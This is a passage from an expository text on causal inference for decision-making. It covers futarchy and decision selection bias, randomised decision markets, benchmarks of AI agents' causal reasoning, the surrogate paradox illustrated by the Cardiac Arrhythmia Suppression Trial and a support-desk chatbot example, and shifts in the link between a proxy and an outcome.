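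### Whether futarchy survives the objection

Hanson had discussed the problem since 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision makers use information that is not in the prices. The remedy is either to let the market make the decision or to let the decision makers trade. In the example above, if board members traded on what they knew, the two prices would be 62% and 60%, or 82% and 80%, correctly putting the chatbot 2 points ahead either way. Hanson also constructed a case in which the bias reverses the advice on whether to dismiss a chief executive, but found such reversals rare when he varied the assumptions.

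Dynomight's answer was a thought experiment in which the market does decide. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays a dollar per share if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Shortly before trading ends, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. Buying B early is a very good bet, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. Bolton Bailey ran this market on the play-money site Manifold. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, reports that traders bid coin B up to about 90%.

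In that experiment the final prices were sound, because everyone knew by then what coin B was. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson also analyses a version in which the error can last until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the market ends at once, on a 2 everyone learns what coin B is, and otherwise nothing happens. The market is therefore as likely to end before the news as after it. If B is ahead, a bet on B has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795 probability of not being refunded and a 0.59 probability of winning, so a share is worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. A share in A is worth 60 cents, so if the market ends before the news, B is chosen even though it is the worse coin.

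The loss in that case is only one percentage point, but it can be larger. Under the same rules, a trick coin with a 45% chance of always landing heads would trade at about 62 cents and still beat coin A.

Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased and that decisions shouldn't rely on a naive reading of them. But he argues that the bias arises only when traders set the price, news then arrives, and somebody decides based on that news. An organisation can avoid this sequence by announcing the decision time just beforehand. If it doesn't know when it will want to decide, it can open a market before each possible decision time with three options: A, B, or wait.

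This answer works well for a decision with a firm date, but it is less convincing for one that a company reaches gradually over several months while news keeps arriving. Other traders' bids also provide new information, so even when market prices determine the decision, only the final prices can safely be read as estimates of effects.

The Manifold newsletter calls the coin market artificial and compares it to gerrymandering, a serious fault in elections that people don't usually take as proof that republics can't work. In practice, traders rarely know the exact odds, and the nature of a policy is seldom revealed on a schedule. The newsletter also reports a second experiment, in which a market chose moves in rock-paper-scissors against a user who had committed to his moves in advance. The market won 4–3, but choosing at random would win such a match half the time, and the newsletter doesn't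 treat the result as a meaningful test.

### Randomising some decisions

If the organiser chooses by chance, the decision has no common cause with the outcome, and the conditional price becomes an estimate of the decision's effect. Always choosing by chance would defeat the purpose of the market, so Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the organiser decides freely, using the prices as a guide. On a 20, the bets stand and the organiser decides by coin flip. Traders get paid only when the choice was random, so they have to forecast what each option would cause.

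The drawback is that one decision in twenty ignores everything anyone knows. That may be acceptable for a support desk, but Dynomight hopes NATO won't decide on a no-fly zone this way. Hanson's less harmful variant is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise adopt, since failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. This should give sound estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates for adopted changes could still be biased.

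*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) sets out the theory for markets that choose among several actions. Traders have a reason to report their true beliefs if every action has some chance of selection, however small, and the organiser scales up the payments to match. If an action has probability φ of being selected, each winning share in it pays 1/φ dollars instead of one. A trader's expected payment then doesn't depend on how likely the action is to be selected, so the organiser can choose the favourite 99% of the time.

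The small probabilities expose the organiser to large payouts. When an action with a 1% chance comes up, the organiser owes $100 per winning share. Traders may buy any number of shares, so the organiser can't know in advance how much money to set aside. Wang and Pfeiffer show that the organiser can move this risk to outside insurers, or to the traders by buying shares from them instead of selling.

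*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* (EDT is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it is evidence for) proposes cancelling 99.9% of markets and settling the rest on random decisions. This ties up traders' money in bets that will almost certainly be refunded. Commenters objected that prediction markets already have too little money, and that few people would study a question that pays out one time in a thousand. One answer is to run a thousand markets and cancel all but one, so that traders can use the same money in all of them. Randomising also works only for people who agree to it, as a commenter on the same post noted. For example, someone who wants to know how a lawsuit by Apple would end cannot make Apple decide at random whether to sue.

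If the company can randomise, it can also assign individual customers to the chatbot or the staff at random, without using a market. A market could still provide an earlier estimate, because traders can forecast the result of a year-long trial before it ends. Since the trial is randomised, their price is a forecast of a causal effect.

### When a confounded estimate picks the right option anyway

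Making the right decision often doesn't require an accurate estimate of an effect, only one that falls on the correct side of the decision threshold. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, consider a firm that will send an offer to any customer if doing so raises their probability of buying by at least one percentage point. If the true effect on a customer is 2 points and a confounded model estimates 8, the firm still correctly sends the offer.

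Confounding can therefore harm a decision, leave it unchanged or even improve it. It does harm if it pushes the estimate to the wrong side of the threshold. It helps if it pushes the estimate further to the correct side, for instance when a model exaggerates the effect of advertising on likely buyers and the true effect is also largest for them. Experiments are expensive and usually small, so an unbiased estimate from one may be noisy enough to land on the wrong side more often than a biased but less noisy estimate from a large log.

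Fernández-Loría and Provost tested a related idea on data from the advertising platform Criteo, which had shown an advertisement to a random 85% of nearly 14 million users. One model estimated how much the advertisement raised each user's chance of buying. A second model, trained only on users who had not seen the advertisement, predicted who would buy without it. On held-out users, targeting by the second model produced at least as many purchases at any given cost. The chance of buying without the advertisement was a good proxy for its effect because users with a high chance also tended to respond more to it.

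Relying on a confounded estimate without a check would be risky. The ticket log gives an effect of almost 19 points when the true effect is zero, so it would appear to justify almost any spending on faster service. In the chatbot market, the confounding reverses the ranking. A confounded estimate ranks options correctly if the bias is small compared with the true difference or points the same way, but the confounded data alone can't show whether either condition holds. Fernández-Loría and Provost could compare their two models because Criteo had randomised who saw the advertisement.

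### Whether AI agents recognise an unanswerable question

Leban and colleagues designed CausalDS, the benchmark that rewards abstaining on unanswerable questions, partly to test whether agents notice a gap like the missing U. For each test scene, their program draws a causal diagram, and a language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story around them. Automated checks test whether the story fits the diagram. The program then generates a table of data from equations that follow the diagram. The agent sees the story and data but not the equations or answers. Because everything is invented, an agent can't succeed by remembering a published study.

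In many scenes the program also hides some important variables. It supplies several noisy measurements of each one but gives the true values for only a few rows. This makes an effect harder to estimate but, by design, never changes whether the effect is identifiable.

One scene concerns the effect of irrigation on soil erosion. The permeability of the subsoil, which nobody has measured, affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much soil washes away. A subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate and affects erosion only through irrigation, which makes it an instrument. The agent has to list the variables that an analyst must not adjust for, or answer that the average effect isn't identifiable. The effect isn't identifiable here, although the instrument makes it tempting to claim an answer. An instrument determines the average effect only with further assumptions, for example that irrigation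 has the same effect on every field, and the story doesn't provide them.

Twelve agents, five built on closed models and seven on open-weight models, took two exams three times each. The realistic exam has 100 tasks in a mix modelled on real datasets. The hard exam has 200 tasks that focus on identification, bias and estimating effects, mostly with the noisiest measurements.

All twelve models recovered the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly, but they differed widely in deciding whether that structure allowed an answer. The most common reasoning error on both exams was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because of an instrument. Models that correctly answered nearly every question with an identifiable effect abstained on only about half of the questions without one. An agent can thus describe the confounder correctly and still report an effect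 that the data can't support.

GPT-6 Astra was the best at these decisions, getting 90.4% of the hard exam's right-or-wrong tasks correct. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 85.4%, and Gemma 4 26B came last with 47.4%. Astra ranked only fourth on the hard exam overall, which GLM 5.3 led, because its intervals for numerical answers were poor. Every model was weakest at intervals. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the interval was centred on the truth but too narrow.

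Leban and colleagues also gave three of the models the same 45 tasks ten times. Astra's results hardly changed between attempts. GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B nearly matched it when the best of several attempts counted, but did much worse when every attempt had to be right, partly because they abstained on some attempts and not on others. Asking an agent the same question several times is therefore an easy check. If it gives an estimate in some runs and declines in others, the manager shouldn't rely on the estimate.

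### Agents that have to collect the evidence

CausalDS gives the agent a fixed dataset, so when confounding makes an effect unidentifiable, abstaining is the only correct response. An agent that can run experiments can still identify the effect if it chooses the right ones. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated production systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The agent has 15 experiments in which to find the cause and recommend a fix. It can record the system as it runs or set any of about 25 controls to any values. The simulation assigns the controls' causal roles at random, so knowing about real greenhouses is little help.

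Each simulated system has one of nine causal structures, and in each structure a different fix looks good in the passive data but fails. An answer is accepted if its fix achieves at least 90% of the best known fix's improvement and the agent's explanation of the cause is mostly right. GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%.

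The rates for the fix alone, in per cent, show which structures caused the most trouble:

| Structure | What misleads | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A variable that shares a cause with the output looks like the cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| Selection | A filter on the records distorts the correlations | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the opposite sign to the effect | 38 | 56 | 39 |
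| Competing causes | Each of two causes explains part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms the other | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Opus ran on 540 systems. The other two ran three times on a set with only six systems per structure, so small differences between them mean little. The leading models often overcame confounding when they could intervene, but a correlation with the wrong sign still misled Opus and Sol in most cases. All of them failed on systems that needed two separate repairs or a different treatment for each subgroup.

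Chen and colleagues found that most open-weight models tried a control that acts on the true cause, by itself, in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually tried the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. Agents that tried a working fix almost always recommended it, so the investigations failed mainly because of the choice of experiments, not because agents misread the results.

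A second set of tasks gives the agent a causal question to answer from data or experiments. On the simplest questions, using an agent design that plans and analyses in separate stages, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% and Astra 62%, although Astra scored higher on repairs. A high score on causal questions an agent is given is therefore weak evidence that it can investigate a failing system.

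## The surrogate paradox: when improving the proxy worsens the outcome

A sound experiment can still make a harmful treatment look good if the experimenters measure only a proxy. The best-known case comes from heart medicine.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that this kind of evidence led to the drugs' approval before anyone had shown an effect on deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to measure that effect.

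The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes an unusual design in which each patient tried one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine) before the main comparison. Patients were eligible if they had at least six of the extra beats per hour, with mild symptoms or none. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the initial phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. The trial therefore compared deaths only among people in whom a drug was already known to improve the proxy.

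After an average of ten months, the patients on encainide or flecainide had died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch reports the totals from the final analysis.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, preliminary report | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
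| All deaths | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Patients, final analysis | 755 | 743 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a follow-on trial of moricizine, which the investigators also stopped early, after an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

These results come from people who had recently had a heart attack and whose extra heartbeats caused them little trouble. The 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the results to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

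### A definition in average causal effects

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the pattern the surrogate paradox. Write ACE(A → B) for the average causal effect of A on B. If higher values of the surrogate S and the outcome Y are better, a treatment T produces the paradox when

ACE(T → S) > 0 and ACE(S → Y) > 0, but ACE(T → Y) < 0.

Many writers use the term more loosely and require only that S and Y are positively associated. The heart trial fits this looser definition. It is unclear whether it fits the strict one, because the evidence before the trial was only that extra beats predict death. Nobody had shown that suppressing them by some harmless means would save lives.

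### Why two positive links don't make a positive chain

It is natural to reason that if T goes with more S, and S goes with more Y, then T must go with more Y. Correlations don't work this way. If T and S have correlation a, and S and Y have correlation b, the lowest possible correlation between T and Y is

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

This lower bound is above zero only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If both correlations are 0.6, it is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so the treatment could go with a worse outcome even though both links are fairly strong. Each correlation can be pictured as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.6 is an angle of about 53 degrees, and two such turns in the same direction make about 106 degrees, which is past a right angle, where the cosine is negative.

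In a randomised trial, the correlation between T and Y has the same sign as the treatment's effect, so the rule applies directly to surrogates. In the earlier example, the staff closed 60% of tickets within a day and the chatbot closed 80%. If half the tickets go to each, the correlation between T and S is 0.22. The correlation between closing and staying would then have to exceed 0.97 for the two correlations alone to guarantee that the chatbot keeps more customers. That correlation is about 0.26 among the staff's own tickets, where 90% of customers with quick closures stay and 70% of the rest do.

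Most surrogates in practical use will fail this test, so justifying one requires knowledge of how T, S and Y are connected. Failing the test doesn't make the paradox likely, since −0.28 is the worst case and the true figure could equally be positive.

### Three routes to the paradox

The simplest route is a harmful direct path. Score the speed of closing as S and the customer's loyalty as Y, and let U be how easy the problem is (the reverse of difficulty). Suppose that

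S = T + U and Y = 2S − 3T.

The chatbot raises the speed score by 1, which adds 2 points of loyalty, but it lowers loyalty by 3 points in other ways, perhaps because customers dislike talking to it, for a net effect of −1. Loyalty (Y) is exactly 2S for the staff's tickets and 2S − 3 for the chatbot's, so speed (S) predicts loyalty perfectly within each group. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, note that even a perfect correlation between surrogate and outcome does not rule out a harmful treatment.

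Confounding is another route. Keep S = T + U, but now let

Y = −S + 3U.

Customers dislike being hurried, so each extra point of speed lowers loyalty by one point. But easy problems close quickly and leave customers content. Within each group, a ticket that scores one point higher on speed comes with two more points of loyalty, because its problem is also one point easier. The chatbot speeds up the ticket without making the problem easier, so loyalty falls by one point. This is a paradox only in the looser sense, because speed (S) harms loyalty (Y) and their positive association is not causal.

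These two support desks produce exactly the same data, because substituting S − T for U in the second formula gives Y = 2S − 3T, which is the first formula. Even a year-long randomised trial that recorded T, S and Y for every customer could not distinguish them. It would correctly show that the chatbot loses customers, but not what to do next. Getting the human staff to work faster would raise loyalty by 2 points for each point of speed if the paradox comes from the direct path, but lower it by 1 if it comes from confounding.

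The paradox can also arise without any direct path and with a surrogate that never harms anyone, if the treatment improves the surrogate for people who hardly need it and worsens it for people who do. Take 100 customers with tickets:

| | Customers | Ticket with staff | Ticket with chatbot | Change in number who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick closing raises the chance of staying by 10 points | 80 | Open | Closed | +8 |
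| Quick closing decides whether they stay | 20 | Closed | Open | −20 |
| All | 100 | 20 closed | 80 closed | −12 |

The chatbot closes 60 more tickets within a day and loses 12 more customers. Closing a ticket raises a customer's chance of staying by 28 percentage points on average (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100), so both links are positive and causal, and the case meets the strict definition. An agent that multiplied the two average effects, 0.60 × 0.28, would forecast that about 17 more customers stay. Yin and colleagues show that multiplying the effects is correct if the treatment works only through the surrogate and the surrogate and outcome have no unrecorded common cause. Here the second condition fails because the kind of customer affects both and was not recorded.

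Chen, Geng and Jia illustrated this route with invented figures for a heart drug, which Yin and colleagues reproduce. In 70% of patients, the irregular beats barely affect survival, since 98% survive with them and 99% without. Among the other 30%, 98% survive if the beats are suppressed and none survive otherwise. The drug raises the share of patients whose beats are suppressed from 2% to 99% in the group that doesn't need it, and lowers it from 98% to 79% in the group that does. Overall, suppression rises by 62 percentage points and survival falls by 5.

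The design of the real trial makes this explanation unlikely there. Everyone in the main comparison had already responded to a drug, so it can have increased extra beats in only a few patients, at least at first. A direct path from the drugs to death is more likely. Of the 37 additional deaths in the final analysis, 27 were from arrhythmia, which suggests that the drugs provoked fatal irregularities even though they could suppress minor ones. The mechanism was still unknown in 1991.

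### Prentice's criterion

Statisticians were trying to define a trustworthy surrogate before the heart trial's results came out. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a surrogate should give a valid test of whether the treatment has any effect on the true outcome. Under this definition, the treatment groups should differ on the surrogate if and only if they differ on the outcome.

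To make this usable, Prentice required that the rate of the outcome at any time depend on the history of the surrogate and not, in addition, on the treatment:

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)),

where λ is the rate at time t, S(t) is the surrogate's history up to then and x is the treatment. This is screening off, P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S), written for events that unfold over time. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the differences in the surrogate mustn't happen to cancel out in their effect on average risk.

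The criterion is hard to meet even in a favourable case. Prentice considers using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for breast cancer deaths when comparing screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

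A surrogate in this sense is also specific to a particular set of treatments. Blood pressure might be a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking habits could be a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing education programmes, but would be useless when comparing protective drugs. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogates and pointed to a large trial that had improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

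Chen, Geng and Jia showed that a surrogate can meet the criterion and still produce the paradox. One reason is that Prentice asked for a valid test of whether there is an effect, and such a test doesn't establish the effect's direction. Suppose the support desk scores each ticket 2 if it closes within a day, 1 if it closes within a week and 0 if it takes longer, and that retention depends on the score in the same way regardless of who handles the ticket.

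| Ticket closes | Customers who stay | Share of staff's tickets | Share of chatbot's tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a day (2) | 85% | 10% | 60% |
| Within a week (1) | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Later (0) | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Average score | | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Overall retention | | 76.5% | 71% |

The criterion holds exactly, higher scores go with higher retention, and the chatbot raises the average score. Retention still falls by 5.5 points, because the chatbot is very fast on most tickets but very slow on many others, and the slow ones affect retention more. This couldn't happen if the score had only two levels, closed within a day or not, because if screening off holds and customers whose tickets are closed within a day are more likely to stay, closing more tickets within a day has to go with higher retention.

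Common causes are the other reason. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that Prentice's model leaves them out, and that comparing people who have the same surrogate value is different from setting the surrogate to that value. An example in Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, shows how far apart the two can be. Leaving out constants and random noise, it is

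S = T + W and Y = S − 2T − 4W,

where W is an unrecorded common cause. The treatment raises S by 1, S raises Y by 1, and the treatment lowers Y by 1 overall. Now compare treated and untreated people with the same S. With the noise levels in the example, the treated ones have a W that is half a point lower on average, which adds 2 points to their Y and exactly hides the direct harm of 2. Treatment and outcome look unrelated once S is known, so the criterion is satisfied.

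In that example, the recorded association between S and Y is negative. A forecaster who used it would correctly predict harm, while one who relied on an experiment showing that S improves Y would wrongly predict a benefit. The second forecaster better understands how S affects Y, but makes the worse forecast because they don't know enough about the other causal paths.

Checking P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S) for the chatbot is also difficult in practice, because it requires a year of subscription data from customers who used the chatbot. A company with those data could answer its question directly.

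### Conditions that rule the paradox out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions that together exclude the average paradox when the treatment is randomised. Here, m₁(s) is the average outcome among treated people whose surrogate equals s, and m₀(s) is the same average among untreated people.

- The outcome rises with the surrogate: m₀(s) never falls as s increases.
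- The treatment raises the whole distribution of the surrogate: P(S > s | T = 1) ≥ P(S > s | T = 0) for every s.
- No harm remains at a given surrogate level: m₁(s) ≥ m₀(s) for every s.

The reason they suffice is that the treatment's effect on the outcome splits into two sums over the levels of s:

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = Σ [m₁(s) − m₀(s)] P(s | T = 1) + Σ m₀(s) [P(s | T = 1) − P(s | T = 0)].

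The sum containing m₁(s) − m₀(s) can't be negative if no harm remains at any level of s. The other sum can't be negative if the treatment moves people towards higher values of s and the outcome rises with s.

The company can check much of this early. A month of random assignment would show whether the chatbot speeds up closing times across the whole distribution, including the slowest tickets. That check would have revealed the problem at the desk whose average score rose from 1.0 to 1.3 while the share of tickets taking more than a week rose from 10% to 30%. The company can also join old tickets to subscription records to see whether customers were more likely to stay when staff closed their tickets faster.

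The remaining condition is that outcomes are no worse under the new treatment at a given level of the proxy. Checking it requires outcome data from the new treatment. This condition failed in all three routes to the paradox. In both sets of formulas, the chatbot's customers were 3 points less loyal at equal speed. In the example with 100 customers, everyone whose ticket the staff closed stayed. If 70% of the other 80 stay when their tickets are left open, then 80% of the customers whose tickets the chatbot closes will stay. A quickly closed ticket therefore predicts lower loyalty under the chatbot than under the staff, even though the chatbot has no direct effect on loyalty. An earlier trial of a similar chatbot could support the condition, but only if its result carries over to this one.

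VanderWeele (2013) gave a version that keeps the unrecorded common causes W in view. As Ma and colleagues state it, E(Y | t, s, w) must not fall as either t or s rises, and P(S > s | t, w) must not fall as t rises, for every value of w. No dataset can confirm this while W is unrecorded, but each way of violating it corresponds to one of the three routes. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists the questions VanderWeele suggested asking about any proposed surrogate:

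- Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate?
- Might confounding explain the association between the surrogate and the outcome?
- Might the treatment change the surrogate for different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

If the answer to each question is "probably not", it is reasonable to trust the surrogate. For closing times and a chatbot, the answers to at least the first two questions are closer to "probably".

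Yin and colleagues instead ask when the available data can rule out the paradox without any assumption about the common causes. They suppose that the treatment works only through a yes-or-no surrogate, and that the analyst knows the surrogate's effect on the outcome, γ. The paradox is then impossible if γ is greater than the smaller of 2g + h and k + g. Among people on the existing treatment, g is the share with both a good surrogate and a good outcome, and h is the share with neither. Among people on the new treatment, k is the share with a bad surrogate.

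These shares come from old data on the existing treatment and surrogate data on the new one. Knowing only that γ is positive is never enough to rule out the paradox. A proof also shows that if γ falls short, some set of common causes would produce both the same data and the paradox, so no better rule of this kind exists.

For the support desk with closing rates of 60% and 80%, the threshold is 0.2 + 0.54 = 0.74. To exceed it, closing a ticket within a day would have to raise the chance of staying by more than 74 percentage points, but even the raw gap between the two groups of customers is only 20 points. Yin and colleagues found the same problem with blood pressure. They used a trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment in people with diabetes, along with older data and an assumed death rate, to estimate the effect of normal blood pressure on ten-year survival at 1.35 percentage points.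 The threshold was 68.8 points, or 92.7 if the treatment might also affect survival directly, and they recommended collecting data on deaths.

Blood pressure fails this rule by such a wide margin, which shows that the rule is too strict for everyday use. It allows for common causes of any strength, including ones no doctor would find plausible. The rule is still useful because it shows that people's confidence in surrogates comes mostly from medical knowledge, not from the data.

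### A good average can hide harm to individuals

Ma and colleagues define an individual version of the paradox, which can occur even when the average version is ruled out. In its simplest form, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and a better surrogate worsens nobody's outcome, yet the treatment harms some people's outcomes. In one of their constructed examples, which satisfies Prentice's criterion, the treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points while harming 23.5% of people.

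They compare it to warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes by making the blood less likely to clot. Preventing strokes improves survival, but warfarin makes some patients bleed, and a few may die who would otherwise have lived. Only one of the criteria they examined ruled out the individual paradox without further assumptions. It requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate and that the surrogate have only two levels, because with three levels the paradox can still occur.

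A trial can't show how many people were harmed in this sense, because nobody observes the same person with and without the treatment. Whether such harm matters depends on the estimand. The manager asked about the number of customers kept, and in that total, gains and losses offset each other. If the customers lost are mostly disabled people who can't use a chatbot, the company may care about them separately and should look at that group's retention.

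### Estimating the risk of the paradox

When the conditions can't be checked, an analyst can still estimate how badly they would have to fail for the paradox to occur. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), Hsiao and colleagues consider an old study with data on both surrogate and outcome and a new study with data only on the surrogate. They let the relationship between surrogate and outcome in the new study differ randomly from that in the old study, and calculate how often the treatment's effect on the outcome is negative, which they call the resilience probability. The resilience bound is a low quantile of the same distribution of effects.

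In the earlier support desk example, the chatbot raises retention if 90% of the customers whose tickets it closes within a day stay, and lowers it if fewer than 85% do. Suppose the 90% comes from another company's year-long trial, and the analyst's uncertainty about it is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points. Then the chance of the paradox is 11%, and there is a 5% chance of losing more than 1.3 customers per hundred. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of the paradox is 0.6%.

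The answer depends heavily on how much drift the analyst allows, which is hard to judge from a single earlier study. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) estimates the drift from the differences among several past studies. In 2026, Hsiao and colleagues also developed conditions that are sufficient for avoiding the paradox and that analysts can assess empirically.

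*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limitation shared by all trials. A trial shows how S and Y vary together within the treated group and within the untreated group, but it can't show how one person's result with the treatment relates to the same person's result without it. Conventional methods fill this gap with an assumption, such as that the two results are independent given the person's recorded characteristics.

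Liu and colleagues instead consider a whole range of pairings consistent with the trial. For a single surrogate, let Δ_S and Δ_Y be the treatment's effects on one person's surrogate and outcome. The analyst predicts Δ_Y as β times Δ_S, and the usefulness of a given β is the reduction in squared error compared with predicting no effect for anyone:

R(β) = 2β E[Δ_S Δ_Y] − β² E[Δ_S²].

For each β, the method finds the pairing that makes R smallest, then picks the β with the largest worst-case R. Setting β to zero ignores the surrogate and always gives an R of zero, so the chosen β never gives a negative R for any pairing in the range. If some plausible pairing would make the surrogate misleading, β shrinks towards zero. A worst-case R above zero guarantees that the average product of β Δ_S and Δ_Y is positive under every pairing considered. A worst-case R of zero doesn't prove that the surrogate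 is bad.

Liu and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't rule out the average paradox. In the table of 100 customers, the ticket outcome improves in 80 cases and the customer becomes more likely to stay, while in the other 20 the ticket outcome worsens and the customer leaves. The two effects always have the same sign, and their average product is +0.28, but the desk still closes 60 more tickets overall and loses 12 more customers.

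They tried the method on kidney disease, using the change in the kidneys' filtration rate after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. They learned β from each of three trials and used it to predict the treatment effect in a fourth, small trial of a very-low-protein diet. The effect measured directly in that trial was 1.66 (standard error 0.72).

| Trial used to learn β | Patients | Worst-case usefulness (maximum 1) | Worst-case prediction | Conventional prediction |
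|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPA-CKD | 4,041 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| MDRD-A | 584 | 0.28 | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| ALTITUDE | 8,150 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.88 |

The surrogate and the outcome here are the same measurement taken six months apart, about as close as a surrogate can get, yet the largest trial still gave no support that held in the worst case. The cautious prediction from that trial, no effect, was also wrong, though by less than the conventional prediction. In simulations, the conventional method was often more accurate when its assumption suited the data. The standard errors in the kidney example are large (8.4 for the conventional prediction from ALTITUDE), so the example shows how the methods behave but can't establish which predicts better.

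### The case for surrogates, and how often they fail

Sometimes nobody can measure the outcome in time, or at all. Hughes and colleagues give the example of yellow fever, which doesn't circulate in Europe, so European trials of a vaccine measure antibodies instead of counting infections. Prentice notes that a surrogate that appears sooner or more often than the outcome can shrink a trial enough to make it feasible. If researchers refuse to use surrogates, some good treatments will arrive years late or never get tested.

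Plentiful data on an imperfect proxy can lead to better decisions than scarce data on the outcome itself. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) shows this in a simulated setting where outcome data were scarce. It compares ways of making decisions by their regret, or how much they lose relative to the best possible decisions. Relying only on the few available outcomes gave a relative regret of 77%, compared with 35% for relying on the surrogate and 40% for relying on a prediction of the outcome built from the surrogate.

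The same simulations include a designed paradox in which the error is the reverse of the one with the heart drugs. The treatment raises the surrogate, and the surrogate lowers the outcome, but the treatment also has a direct benefit large enough to outweigh this harm. The true effect is +0.41, while the estimate from the surrogate is −0.09. A company that relied on this estimate would reject a change that helps its customers, and would probably never discover the mistake.

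A surrogate can also work for one treatment and fail for another, as Prentice expected. Yin and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis that linked cholesterol-lowering treatments to higher overall mortality. Statins, however, lower both cholesterol and deaths. Similarly, how well closing times have worked for evaluating new staff rotas is weak evidence of how well they would work for evaluating a chatbot.

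The known failures don't show how often surrogates fail. A failure is discovered only when someone measures the outcome, and researchers don't choose at random which surrogates to check. They may check the ones they already doubt, which would make surrogates look worse than they are. But harm from a treatment that nobody follows up goes uncounted. The heart trial needed about 1,500 patients and ten months to reveal a difference of almost five percentage points in deaths, and a trial of that size could easily have missed a difference of one point.

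## Regime change: when the link between proxy and outcome stops holding

The link between a proxy and an outcome can change after it has been measured. A company could spend a year confirming that customers whose tickets are closed quickly tend to stay, and the link could fail the next year because its customers, its software or its staff's incentives had changed. The old figures can be corrected for some of these changes, but others make them useless.

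### A new mix of customers, or a new meaning for a closed ticket

At the earlier desk, half the tickets were easy and half were hard. Staff closed 90% of the easy tickets and 30% of the hard ones within a day. 90% of customers with easy tickets stayed, as did 60% of those with hard tickets. Among customers whose tickets were closed within a day, 82.5% stayed.

Now the company launches a complicated product, which shifts the mix to 20% easy and 80% hard but changes nothing else. Of every hundred tickets, staff close 18 easy ones and 24 hard ones within a day, so the share of customers who stay after a quick closure falls to (18 × 0.9 + 24 × 0.6)/42, or about 73%. An agent that applied the old link to the new closing rate would forecast that 71.6% of all customers stay, when 66% actually do. If the company recorded difficulty, the agent could correct the forecast by reweighting for the new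 mix, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66.

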